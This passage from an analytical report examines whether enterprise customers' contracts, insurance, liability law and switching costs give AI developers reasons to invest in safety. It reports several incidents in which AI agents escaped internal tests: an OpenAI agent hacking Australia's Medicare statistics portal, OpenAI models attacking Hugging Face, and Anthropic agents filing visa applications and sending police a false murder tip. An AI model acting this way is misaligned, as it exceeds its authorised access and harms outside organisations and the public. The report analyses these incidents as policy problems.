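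Even if both figures are right, they do not prove that customers were indifferent. If customers worth $2 billion a year, or 5% of the August run rate, had left OpenAI over the breach, that would have been a serious protest. OpenAI could still have reached $70 billion by adding $32 billion of new business instead of $30 billion, and an outsider who saw only the totals could not have told the difference.

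Some customers may also have been unhappy but unable to leave quickly, since changing models takes time and money. Others may have seen little point in switching, because Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes. And if a company had planned to triple its spending on OpenAI but only doubled it, its spending would still show up as growth.

The figures rule out departures large enough to outweigh new demand. Learning more would require renewal rates from before and after July, and the reasons customers gave for leaving or spending less.

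If Mowshowitz is right that a strong OpenAI model contributed to Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, some customers left Anthropic for the company responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The slowdown may therefore not have been a penalty for Anthropic's disclosures, even though they came during those months.

### Australia as victim, regulator and customer

The Australian breach is a useful test because a national government can respond in more ways than a bank can. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, while researching public spending on medicine for an internal OpenAI test. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health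 portal* (2026) reported that this might be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The late warning angered the government more than the damage did. On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, compiled a timeline from them. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after searching through billions of past test and training runs. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it. It sent the warning to a public mailbox for reports of security flaws. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the delay between discovering the breach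 and giving notice to "validating and investigating the facts".

The government was slow too. Its security staff opened the email about a day and a half after it arrived, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until 19 September. Meanwhile, officials worried that OpenAI would publish the news first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to agree not to publish without mutual consent. A public body that wants prompt warnings for itself may therefore prefer a delay before other customers hear about the same problem.

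Australia responded forcefully in public as a regulator. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced the breach on 24 September. He set up a taskforce to review how the government handles AI-related cyber incidents and to examine whether OpenAI had committed an offence. Information Age reported that new national standards might require AI companies to report accidental hacks.

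Albanese had committed to the planned AI legislation before he knew of the Medicare breach, so the breach did not cause it. Sinha and Maguire (2026) reported the plan in *Australian PM announces national AI framework, legislation expected in 2027* on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed its own breach. Baker McKenzie, writing in August in *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), already expected a bill in early 2027. The Medicare case gave Albanese a better argument for the law and may affect its provisions on reporting.

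It is unclear whether Australia also used its power as a customer. In September, Albanese and his deputy, Richard Marles, announced an investigation, a review and possible changes to the law. They did not announce a ban on government use of OpenAI's products, a suspended contract or a new condition for AI suppliers. Agencies may have raised the matter privately with OpenAI or with companies that resell its models. A purchasing rule could have taken effect sooner than a new law, because an agency could have put a deadline for incident notices into its next contract without waiting for Parliament.

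### What moved the developers

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was slowing the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). On 25 September, it halted training of its newest models and said it would restart only with additional safeguards, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents*.

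OpenAI's own discoveries are the most direct explanation. The July attack surprised its officials, and a subsequent search of old records uncovered the Medicare breach. Hugging Face also contributed by disclosing the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. After that disclosure, OpenAI could hardly have kept the whole matter private.

Most of the named people who then demanded more information were researchers and former insiders. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted to know how AI companies use their own models internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works for a rival, asked for a detailed transcript. The day the article appeared, OpenAI promised to publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Of those quoted, Michele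 Catasta, president of the AI coding company Replit, probably came closest to speaking as a customer. He said the industry had to understand the attack deeply to succeed, but did not threaten to take his business elsewhere.

Governments added pressure before the September pause. Australia announced the Medicare breach the day before it, and Mint described growing demands from lawmakers and technology experts for developers to slow down. The US president, however, said the country would not be "putting on brakes". Government pressure may not have caused the pause, because OpenAI was also finding more incidents in its own records.

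Customers may have influenced these decisions in private, or OpenAI may have acted partly to keep their confidence. But there is no public record of a customer demanding a slowdown, and without such a demand, a developer has no particular sale to lose by refusing. OpenAI accepted the kind of delays that the hundred large buyers in the earlier calculation could not have secured by threatening to leave.

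Anthropic's decision in February went in the opposite direction. Its fear of less careful rivals is more realistic when customers choose mainly on performance and price.

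## Why enterprise contracts do not price catastrophic risk

Enterprise contracts give customers who choose a model on performance and price little reason to choose differently. A contract prices a risk when it makes one side pay if things go wrong, which gives that side a reason to reduce the risk or charge for carrying it. Standard contracts for frontier models do this for copyright disputes and some of the buyer's losses, but for almost none of the harm that a serious failure in a developer's safety practices could do to the public.

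### What the standard terms cover

Large customers can negotiate, but they usually start from the supplier's published terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern business use of Claude. OpenAI had a longer Services Agreement, dated May 2025, which it replaced on 1 January 2026. The new version has the same exclusion of indirect losses, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. AWS (2026), which also offers other developers' models, has one general agreement for its cloud services.

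| Clause | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Service will largely match its documentation | None on the service, which comes "as is" | None on the service, which comes "as is" |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months for the service at fault |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Indirect losses, including lost profits, lost data and the cost of a substitute | Indirect losses, lost profits and downtime |
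| Supplier's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims over its content, its applications or its breaches of the agreement | Claims over its data or its breaches of the usage rules | Claims over any use of the services |
| Changes to the service | Customer may leave if an update materially reduces what the service can do | No specific clause, but the customer may leave at any time | 12 months' notice before AWS ends an important function, with exceptions |

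OpenAI's warranty gives a customer a claim if the product doesn't work as documented. If the documentation doesn't cover how OpenAI secures its unreleased models, the warranty doesn't help a customer who is worried about that.

Anthropic's liability cap applies even if the company was negligent, as far as the law allows. OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, and ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same exception from the current version of OpenAI's terms. A reckless safety failure could therefore cost OpenAI more than a year's fees, but each customer could claim only for its own losses.

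The caps don't apply to the indemnities, which are the strongest protection these suppliers offer. If a publisher sues a customer because Claude copied its book, Anthropic will usually defend the case and pay any judgment. OpenAI's *Service Terms* extend its indemnity for Enterprise customers to claims about the model's output. Owners of intellectual property are the only outsiders whose losses these suppliers agree to cover.

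For other harm to outsiders, the indemnities protect the supplier. Suppose a lender builds a loan-screening tool on an OpenAI model, and a rejected applicant sues OpenAI. Under the May 2025 agreement, the lender has to cover OpenAI's costs, without a cap, because the claim relates to the lender's application. This gives buyers a reason to care about deployment safety, since their own products might hurt outsiders, but no reason to worry about an agent that breaks out of OpenAI's internal tests, where no customer's application is involved.

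Third parties can't enforce any of these promises, and OpenAI expressly ruled out any rights for them. But the caps don't bind third parties either, so they can still sue the developer under general law, where they usually have to prove that the developer was careless.

OpenAI's data processing addendum (OpenAI, 2025) requires the company to tell a customer "without undue delay" about a breach of personal data that it processes for that customer, but the duty covers no other incidents. The July attack on Hugging Face would not have required OpenAI to notify customers whose data the agents never touched. Anthropic's main terms require customers to report a compromised account promptly, but they do not require Anthropic to report a safety incident.

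Audit rights are just as narrow. OpenAI agreed to send customers a confidential copy of an independent report on its security controls, on request and at most once a year. Where data protection law requires it, OpenAI's addendum also lets customers inspect the company at their own expense, but only to check how it handles personal data. Anthropic's main terms give customers no right of inspection, although customers must answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about how they use Claude.

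Buying through a cloud platform changes little. Anthropic is the seller of Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, and its own terms apply there, with the same cap and indemnity. A software company that uses Claude this way therefore has a contract with Anthropic, but its customers still don't. AWS's standard agreement also rejects extra terms in tender documents or questionnaires, so any assurances a buyer collected on a form like the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet would not bind AWS.

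Lawyers who negotiate better terms concentrate on their clients' own problems. The law firm Loeb held two roundtables on AI contracts in New York in February 2026. Participants talked about stopping vendors from training models on clients' data, and about remedies for false answers, such as requiring the vendor to retrain the model. The firm's account does not mention any demands about dangerous capabilities, stolen models or the containment of tests.

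### A catastrophe in numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. A customer pays a developer $10 million a year under a contract that caps liability at twelve months' fees. Each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that the developer's model causes $100 billion of damage to the public, perhaps because a thief copies it and uses it to attack power grids. The expected social loss is

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year

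The developer's expected liability to this customer is at most

0.001 × $10 million = $10,000 a year

That is one ten-thousandth of the social loss, assuming the customer can claim the full cap. If the damage falls entirely on other people, the customer has nothing to claim, and the developer owes nothing under the contract.

Now suppose that better security would halve the chance of the disaster, saving the public $50 million a year on average. A customer that would suffer no damage itself would pay nothing for this. Suppose instead that the customer would lose $5 million in sales, on top of the public's loss, and could not recover it because the contract excludes lost sales. The extra security is then worth

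0.0005 × $5 million = $2,500 a year

to the customer, or 0.005% of what it is worth to the public. A sensible purchasing manager would not spend an afternoon negotiating for it.

### Why the price is missing

The biggest gap is harm to third parties. Suppose the developer has 1,000 customers like this one. Even acting together, they would pay at most $2.5 million a year for the extra security, so they would refuse if it cost $20 million, even though the public would gain $50 million. A contract could promise compensation to outsiders, but neither the buyer nor the developer has a reason to include this, because they would be spending their own money on people who have no part in the negotiation.

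If the security cost only $2 million, the 1,000 customers would gain by paying for it jointly. But each customer gets the same protection whether or not it contributes, so each would rather free-ride by letting the others pay. Free-riding is less of a problem for deployment safety, because a bank that pays for separate storage of its data keeps most of the benefit. Buyers could overcome free-riding with a shared contract that takes effect only once enough of them have signed, but somebody would have to organise it, and the earlier leverage condition would still apply.

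Some losses also exceed the developer's assets. If the developer in the example owns $60 billion, a $100 billion disaster bankrupts it, and the victims never receive the other $40 billion. Even if courts always held it liable, halving the risk would save it $30 million a year instead of $50 million. Raising the liability cap can't solve this, because the developer can't pay money it doesn't have. A buyer could require it to carry insurance, but only for as much as insurers are willing to cover.

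Insurers are wary of losses that happen together. An insurer might cover 10,000 companies against AI failures for $10 million each, with each company having a one in 1,000 chance of making a claim in any year. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year, costing $100 million, and will very rarely see more than twenty. If all the companies use the same model and a single flaw affects them all at once, the average cost is still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 billion in a bad one, so it needs about 500 times as much money in reserve as it would to cover twenty claims. A buyer can protect itself by using several models, but no contract term can make the losses independent.

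Safety effort is hard for a buyer to observe. Suppose one developer has a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year and a rival has a two in 1,000 chance. Over ten years, the safer developer has a 99% chance of avoiding a disaster and the rival has a 98% chance, so customers can learn almost nothing from a clean record. They would have to examine each developer's practices, including who can copy the model's weights, how staff contain their tests and which results would delay a release.

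A better contract could help more with this problem than with any of the others. It could give an independent auditor access to the developer's internal work and require notice of thefts and escapes, whoever they affected. It could also include a warranty that testing is contained, as Kohel recommended after the July breach. Many customers could rely on the same audit, which would keep each customer's cost low.

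But someone at the buyer has to want these terms, and buyers usually judge their staff on cost and speed. Loeb describes a tension between IT departments, which want a deal quickly, and lawyers, who try to protect the company. A manager who delays a popular tool for three months to ask about unreleased models has to explain the delay without a visible benefit to point to. If a disaster happens, few people will blame the manager for choosing the same supplier as everyone else. The contract with the developer can't change these incentives, but an employer can by giving a safety reviewer the power to block a purchase, as at least one city did. Even a determined reviewer has less bargaining power if changing suppliers is expensive.

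### Insurance

An insurer that covers a developer's liability has a reason to care about development safety because it pays when something goes wrong. It can send engineers to check how the developer contains its tests, charge less for good practice, and refuse to cover bad practice. A buyer would only need to ask for proof of insurance, which takes no technical knowledge.

Since 2025, however, some insurers have been moving to exclude AI from their cover. That year the US insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from the use of AI, intended for policies such as directors' and professional liability. Standard exclusions for general liability policies followed in January 2026, though each insurer can choose whether to use them. A company left uninsured may press its AI supplier for a broader indemnity or carry the risk itself. Neither response does much to make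 AI development safer, because these policies cover the company's own liabilities, not the developer's.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is an attempt to make AI insurable. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines standards, audits and insurance, launched it in 2025. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An auditor checks a company's safeguards, testers attack the agent, and insurers can use the results to decide whether to cover the agent and at what price. A buyer can learn more about how a product behaves from these results than from an ISO 42001 certificate.

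The standard also includes safeguards against people using an agent for cyberattacks or for weapons that could kill on a large scale, so it addresses harm to people outside the contract. But the audit covers only the agent on sale, so a customer-service agent built on Claude could pass without anybody examining how Anthropic protects its unreleased models. A company that insures the agents it helps to certify also has a conflict of interest. It loses money if the standard is too lax, but it earns money by selling policies, so it may be tempted to make the test easy while claims are rare.

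The size of the policy limits how much an insurer will care about a catastrophe. Suppose an insurer covers the developer in the example for up to $500 million. Halving the risk of disaster would save the insurer

0.0005 × $500 million = $250,000 a year

The insurer would pay for an inspection that cost less than this, but it would have no reason to care whether the damage came to $1 billion or $100 billion. It would care more about small accidents, since it would pay for them in full. That could still help the public, because preventing small escapes would also make large ones less likely. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal appears to have done little damage, but the same weak control over tests could lead to something far worse.

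### Strict liability

Developers will buy more insurance if they expect to pay for more of the harm they cause. Outsiders who sue for negligence have to prove that the developer was careless, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the company. Under strict liability, they don't have to prove carelessness, because whoever caused the harm has to pay even if they took care. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compared it to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is responsible for anyone it hurts.

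The idea gained support in October 2026 as more incidents came to light. One of Anthropic's internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the governments involved months later, apparently because it had only just found the incidents in its logs. According to Kahn, the White House then ordered frontier developers to disclose such incidents immediately and help the affected organisations repair any damage. Neither Anthropic's main terms nor OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gave outsiders either protection.

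In the example, a developer that had to pay for all the damage would save $50 million a year by halving the risk, so it would spend $20 million on the security that its customers refused to fund. Nobody would have to prove which precautions were reasonable. The developer's insurers would want to inspect the security before setting a premium.

Buyers too might want to inspect a developer's safety practices if the law also made them liable, or if the developer passed its liability costs on to them. OpenAI's indemnity from customers could already pass on those costs where a customer's application was involved. But a customer that pays $10 million a year could not cover a $100 billion claim. A strict liability law might therefore have to stop developers from shifting all of their liability onto customers.

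Kahn raises three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

Whether liability works depends partly on whether victims can prove their case and whether the developer can pay. Suppose the developer has $60 billion in assets, and victims have only a 50% chance of proving that its model caused the damage. Halving the risk then saves the developer $15 million a year in expected damages, so it no longer gains by spending $20 million on security. Some legal scholars would add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that the developer pays for the risk while it still has the money. Courts would then have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and experts disagree widely about that.

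A company that publishes a model's weights can't see who uses the model, recall it or charge every user for the risk. It might stop publishing weights if it faced unlimited liability, and researchers and smaller companies would lose cheap models that they can run themselves. An exemption for open models would avoid this, but it could also leave a large gap in liability. Sam Altman warned in October of a "coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from increasingly powerful open models. Those models compete with OpenAI's products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but he may still be right.

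The objection about customers' markets matters most for buyer leverage. A developer that is held responsible for everything its customers build may prefer to sell its own legal or medical products, because it can then control how people use the model. It would then compete with some of its customers and depend less on the rest.

The European Union has adopted a limited form of strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable even if it wasn't negligent, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A supplier can't remove this liability by contract. But victims generally have to show that the product was defective. The directive also compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a company can't use it to recover lost business. The directive probably doesn't cover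 harm that a model does during internal tests, before it is put on the market.

The US nuclear power industry combines liability with insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, reactor operators must carry private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund for damage beyond what that insurance covers. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. Each operator may have to pay for an accident at another operator's plant, so operators have a reason to monitor one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an institute that inspects every commercial plant in the country.

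Frontier developers are few enough to try something similar, though they would be reluctant to let rivals see their work. A fund of that size would cover only part of a $100 billion loss. The US law also caps what operators owe, which critics call a subsidy. But each developer would have money at stake in how well the others secured their models and contained their tests. A buyer could then require membership of the scheme as a condition of sale and leave the inspections to people with the knowledge and incentive to do them.

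## Supplier concentration and the cost of switching models

A buyer that wants an audit, an incident notice or proof of insurance has more bargaining power if it can switch to another developer. Large companies have few alternatives, because three developers sell most of the models they use. But switching between those three can be fairly cheap, and business spending has shifted quickly from one to another.

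### How concentrated the market is

Menlo Ventures' *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what enterprises spent on access to language models that year, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Meta's Llama, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller providers shared the other 12%. Menlo, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, asked 495 US decision-makers in November 2025 how much of their AI work ran on each model, gave larger companies more weight, and checked the results against published financial figures.

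Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. The three largest shares alone give

40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

The remaining 12% adds almost nothing if many tiny firms share it and 144 points if one firm holds it all, so the index is between 2,770 and 2,914. The 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Those guidelines are for judging mergers, so a high figure doesn't mean anyone has broken the law.

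Other estimates disagree about who leads. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) of the venture capital firm a16z surveyed executives at 100 large companies and found that OpenAI received about 56% of their spending. a16z invests in OpenAI, so each investor's survey ranked a company it had invested in first, which is a reason for caution about both. The samples also differ, because a16z left out start-ups, and AI coding start-ups use a lot of tokens. Langfuse (2025), whose software records how applications use AI models, measured usage instead of spending across more than 20,000 organisations and put OpenAI at 55.3%, Google at 13.1% and Anthropic at 7.3%.

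The market is highly concentrated on all three estimates. OpenAI's 56% in the a16z survey contributes 3,136 points by itself, and Langfuse's three shares give 3,283. But all of these figures are from before most of the growth in 2026, so the shares may have changed a lot since then. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), more than three and a half times its revenue for the whole of 2025.

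The index also doesn't show how quickly companies gain and lose market share, and a developer in this market can't assume that its customers will stay. By Menlo's figures, OpenAI had 50% of the market in 2023, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%, which gives an index of 2,693 for the three. Two years later the index was almost the same, but OpenAI had lost nearly half its share and Anthropic had more than tripled its own.

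Some buyers have less choice than the index suggests. Menlo put Anthropic's share of the coding market at 54% and OpenAI's at 21%, and those two shares alone give an index of 3,357. The index also treats the developers as independent companies, although they share investors, distributors and data centres.

### Large customers and the cloud companies

Anthropic's customers are much less concentrated than its market. ITPro reported from the prospectus that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. That was about $550 million each, so a threat to leave from either would have been serious. By 2026 no single customer had that large a share. The five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue, and if they were equal, they would add only 125 points to a Herfindahl index of Anthropic's customers.

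About 250 customers each generated at least $10 million in revenue for Anthropic over twelve months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). More than half of the Fortune 500 generated at least $100,000 each.

Rapid growth makes it hard to see whether any of these customers are leaving. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that for every $100 customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900. The calculation includes customers who left or cut back. Anthropic could have lost the customers responsible for a tenth of the original spending and still reached 900% if the rest spent ten times as much as before.

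Amazon, Google and Microsoft have more leverage than an ordinary customer, but their interests conflict. Amazon and Google handled $2.16 billion of Anthropic's sales in 2025, and Reuters noted that this lets them see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Microsoft also needs models for its own products, such as its Copilot assistants. Wang and colleagues found that these assistants lead in both workplace chat and coding.

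The same companies earn money when Anthropic trains and runs more models. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over the next decade. Google and Microsoft were also among the business partners due to buy shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside its stock market listing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Owning shares gives such partners little say in how the company is run. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's non-voting shares belong mainly to strategic business partners.

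Cloud companies also have a commercial interest in competing models. Google sells its own Gemini models, and *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) cites market watchers who say Microsoft receives a fifth of OpenAI's revenue. If Google told Anthropic to delay a model for safety reasons, Anthropic could reasonably suspect that Google wanted to protect Gemini. The prospectus already lists the risk that cloud companies might give their own models better prices or more prominent placement.

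A cloud company could refuse to list models from a developer that failed a security audit, and the developer would lose a sales channel to many customers at once. But those customers might buy the same model through a competing cloud or directly from the developer, so the cloud company could lose business without changing the developer's security practices. The refusal would work better if all three major cloud companies adopted it.

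### What it costs to change models

A programmer can sometimes connect an application to a new model in an afternoon. Most of the cost of switching comes from making sure the application still works and getting permission to use it. Suppose an insurance company pays $2 million a year for the model behind an assistant that handles claims. The figures in this example are invented.

| Step | What the insurer has to do | Cost |
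|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Rewrite instructions that its staff had adjusted to the old model | $60,000 |
| Evaluations | Run its existing tests on past claims and study the new mistakes | $20,000 |
| Agent tools | Reconnect the model to databases and payment systems, then test each action | $100,000 |
| Security approval | Review the new supplier's security, data handling and contract | $50,000 |
| Staff habits | Retrain 400 people for five hours each, at $50 an hour | $100,000 |
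| Total | | $330,000 |

The total is about two months' spending on the model. If the insurer has also promised its current supplier another $1.5 million before the contract ends, leaving costs $1.83 million. The commitment, which the insurer chose to accept in return for a discount, then costs far more than all the technical work.

Such commitments were still fairly small in mid-2026. Kahn reported that in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, or contracted sales it had yet to deliver. That was about four months of revenue at its pace in the first half of the year. Many customers could therefore leave without paying much, though Anthropic is trying to sign more of them to long deals.

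The technical difficulty of switching models depends on what a company has built. Wang and colleagues found that large companies had moved away from fine-tuning (training a model further on their own data) and towards writing better prompts. This makes switching easier, because a company can adapt a prompt for another model but would have to repeat the fine-tuning. Agents are harder to move, since a new model that misreads an instruction might pay a claim instead of just describing it. Menlo classed only 16% of enterprise systems as true agents in late 2025. Both that share and the difficulty of switching have probably risen since.

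The insurer's evaluations cost little in this example because it already has a set of past claims with correct answers. Without one, it would have to build the tests before comparing the two models. Charles Radclyffe, who runs the software company EA Global AI, told ITPro that buyers should insist on the right to export their prompts, workflows and evaluations as well as their data. Jan Karstens of the automation company Avantra warned that moving data will get harder as staff keep more documents, slides and projects inside AI tools. He expects this to become a real problem within one to two years.

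Staff may also choose a tool before the purchasing department knows about it. Menlo estimated that 27% of spending on AI applications started with individual users, compared with 7% for traditional software. A manager who wants to replace such a tool has to persuade people who chose it themselves.

### Using several models and moving between them

Most large companies use more than one developer's models. In the a16z survey, 81% were testing or using at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. These companies have therefore already done some of the work of approving another supplier.

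Companies that use several models often use them for different jobs. Wang and colleagues found OpenAI ahead in general chatbots and customer support, and Anthropic ahead in software development and data analysis. A company that uses ChatGPT for customer service and Claude for programming has two suppliers but may have no tested backup for either job. This helps explain why so many executives in Zapier's poll thought their business couldn't cope without its main AI vendor, even though using several models is common. In the same poll, 81% were at least slightly nervous about lock-in, and 29% were very concerned.

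It is harder to tell how often companies actually leave. OpenAI's share of the enterprise market fell between 2024 and mid-2025, but the market grew so fast that OpenAI need not have lost any customers. Menlo estimated OpenAI's share at 34% in 2024, as quoted by the programmer and AI writer Willison (2024). Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put it at 25% by mid-2025. BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025) reported that enterprise spending on language models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion over roughly the same period. By these figures, OpenAI's enterprise sales grew from about $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion.

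Customers probably moved a lot of their new spending to other developers and left many old systems unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that companies kept using older OpenAI models because they "work well enough". A buyer may therefore put more pressure on a developer by threatening to take its next project elsewhere than by threatening to rebuild an existing system on another developer's model.

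### Why easy switching can favour performance over safety

Low switching costs should make a buyer's threat to leave more believable, but buyers have mostly switched to get better models. According to BigDATAwire's account of Menlo's mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders, "performance dictates vendor choice".

An older Menlo survey seems to contradict this. In 2024, 46% of organisations cited security and safety as a reason for switching models, compared with 44% for price and 42% for performance. The differences are small, though, and a company worried about leaks of its own data could have chosen the same answer as one worried about dangerous models. Menlo also attributed part of Anthropic's growth that year to companies that left GPT-4 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the leading model.

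The earlier leverage condition helps resolve the conflict, because Δp counts only the departures that a refusal causes. Suppose switching is difficult, and a customer has a 15% chance of leaving if the developer refuses its demand and a 5% chance of leaving even if the developer agrees. If switching becomes easy, those chances might rise to 40% and 30%. The customer is much more likely to leave, but Δp is still ten percentage points, so the customer has no more leverage than before.

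Most of the extra departures the developer notices have nothing to do with the demand, so its best response may be to release a better model sooner. Easy switching also increases C, the cost of complying, when a buyer asks for a slower release, because other customers can quickly move to a rival whose new model is ready first. Developers may therefore be less willing to delay.

Buyers are more likely to win demands that don't affect a model's performance or release date. For example, a company that spends $10 million a year on two models that do its work almost equally well could offer to move $2 million of that work to whichever developer agrees to report every escape from its internal tests. Moving the work would cost the company little, so the developers have reason to believe the offer, and agreeing wouldn't slow either of them down. The company would need to have approved both models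 and tested them on the same tasks beforehand. Its leverage may not last long, because the next release could put one model clearly ahead.

### Open-weight models as an alternative

A buyer that is unhappy with all the leading developers can use an open-weight model, either on its own computers or through a hosting company. In late 2025 few large companies did so. Menlo estimated that open models had 11% of the enterprise market, down from 19% a year earlier, and that Chinese open models had about 1%. Executives told Wang and colleagues that they preferred closed models because those models were improving quickly, their companies lacked the staff to run their own, and they trusted the developers with their data. They also said the total costs of using open and closed models were converging as developers and cloud companies cut prices.

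These surveys are a year old, and open-weight models have since become a more realistic option for some work. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM 5.2 to analyse the July attack. The much lower prices that attracted Airbnb and Uber give others a reason to follow. Having a credible, cheaper alternative should also help buyers negotiate discounts.

The option of running an open-weight model is less useful for negotiating about safety. When a developer hosts its own model, it can watch for misuse, fix a newly discovered weakness for every customer and block an abusive user. A buyer that runs an open-weight model has to do this work itself, usually without a warranty or indemnity from the developer. It may also know less about how the developer tested the model.

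The buyer gains some control, because it can test the exact version it will use for as long as it likes, and nobody can change or withdraw that version without its consent. A bank with a strong technical team might end up with better deployment safety than before, but a small company without specialists would probably end up with worse.

A buyer that doesn't pay the developer or have a contract with it gives up almost all its leverage over development safety, because it can't demand an audit or a delay. The developer also can't recall the model if it proves dangerous. If a buyer threatens to switch, a frontier developer could fairly reply that the alternative protects the public less.

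### When the supplier walks away

Suppliers can also end the relationship. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular coding tool. Shah and Kalia (2026) reported that SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of the company behind Cursor earlier that month. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposes a shutoff date of 12 November, which it describes as the maximum notice in the contract. OpenAI also refused to provide future models, including Astra.

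OpenAI explained that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Elon Musk bought the company, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, which like Twitter is now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also cited its responsibility to ensure that customers used Astra properly, in effect applying a safety condition to a buyer.

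Competition may have mattered just as much. SpaceX owns a rival model developer, and OpenAI sells its own coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) described the decision as turning access to models into a competitive weapon. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered, since both led to the same decision.

Cursor was well placed to cope with losing OpenAI as a supplier. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) pointed out that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, a model built with its new owner, on every plan. IDC noted that programmers could keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. A small software company that depended on one model and had no wealthy owner would be in a much weaker position.

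European law offers little help in such a case. Since September 2025, EU rules have let cloud customers switch providers with two months' notice and move their data and applications within 30 days. From January 2027, providers can't charge them for switching. It isn't clear whether access to an AI model counts as a cloud service under these rules. Even if it does, The Next Web observed, the rules don't protect a customer whose supplier leaves.

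The decision also shows that OpenAI was willing to give up a large distributor while demand for its models was strong. A customer planning to make demands has to consider that the developer might withhold the next model. The decision shows how much a buyer could lose in a serious dispute, but it is not evidence that developers punish customers for making safety demands, because Cursor had made none.

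### The outages of 3 September

A second supplier protects a buyer from outages only if the two don't fail at the same time. On the morning of 3 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all had outages. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reconstructed the timeline from their status pages. Anthropic reported errors in several Claude models at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, and by 7:45 all three companies had reported problems. OpenAI and Anthropic announced fixes at about 9:15, and xAI at 10:05.

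SpaceX, which runs xAI's Grok models, blamed a failure at its data centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners". It didn't name them, but Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which is also in Memphis. The same failure may have affected both Grok and Claude. OpenAI attributed its trouble to a routing error that began at about 7:43. Some users suggested that people who couldn't use Claude or Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it, but nobody has confirmed this.

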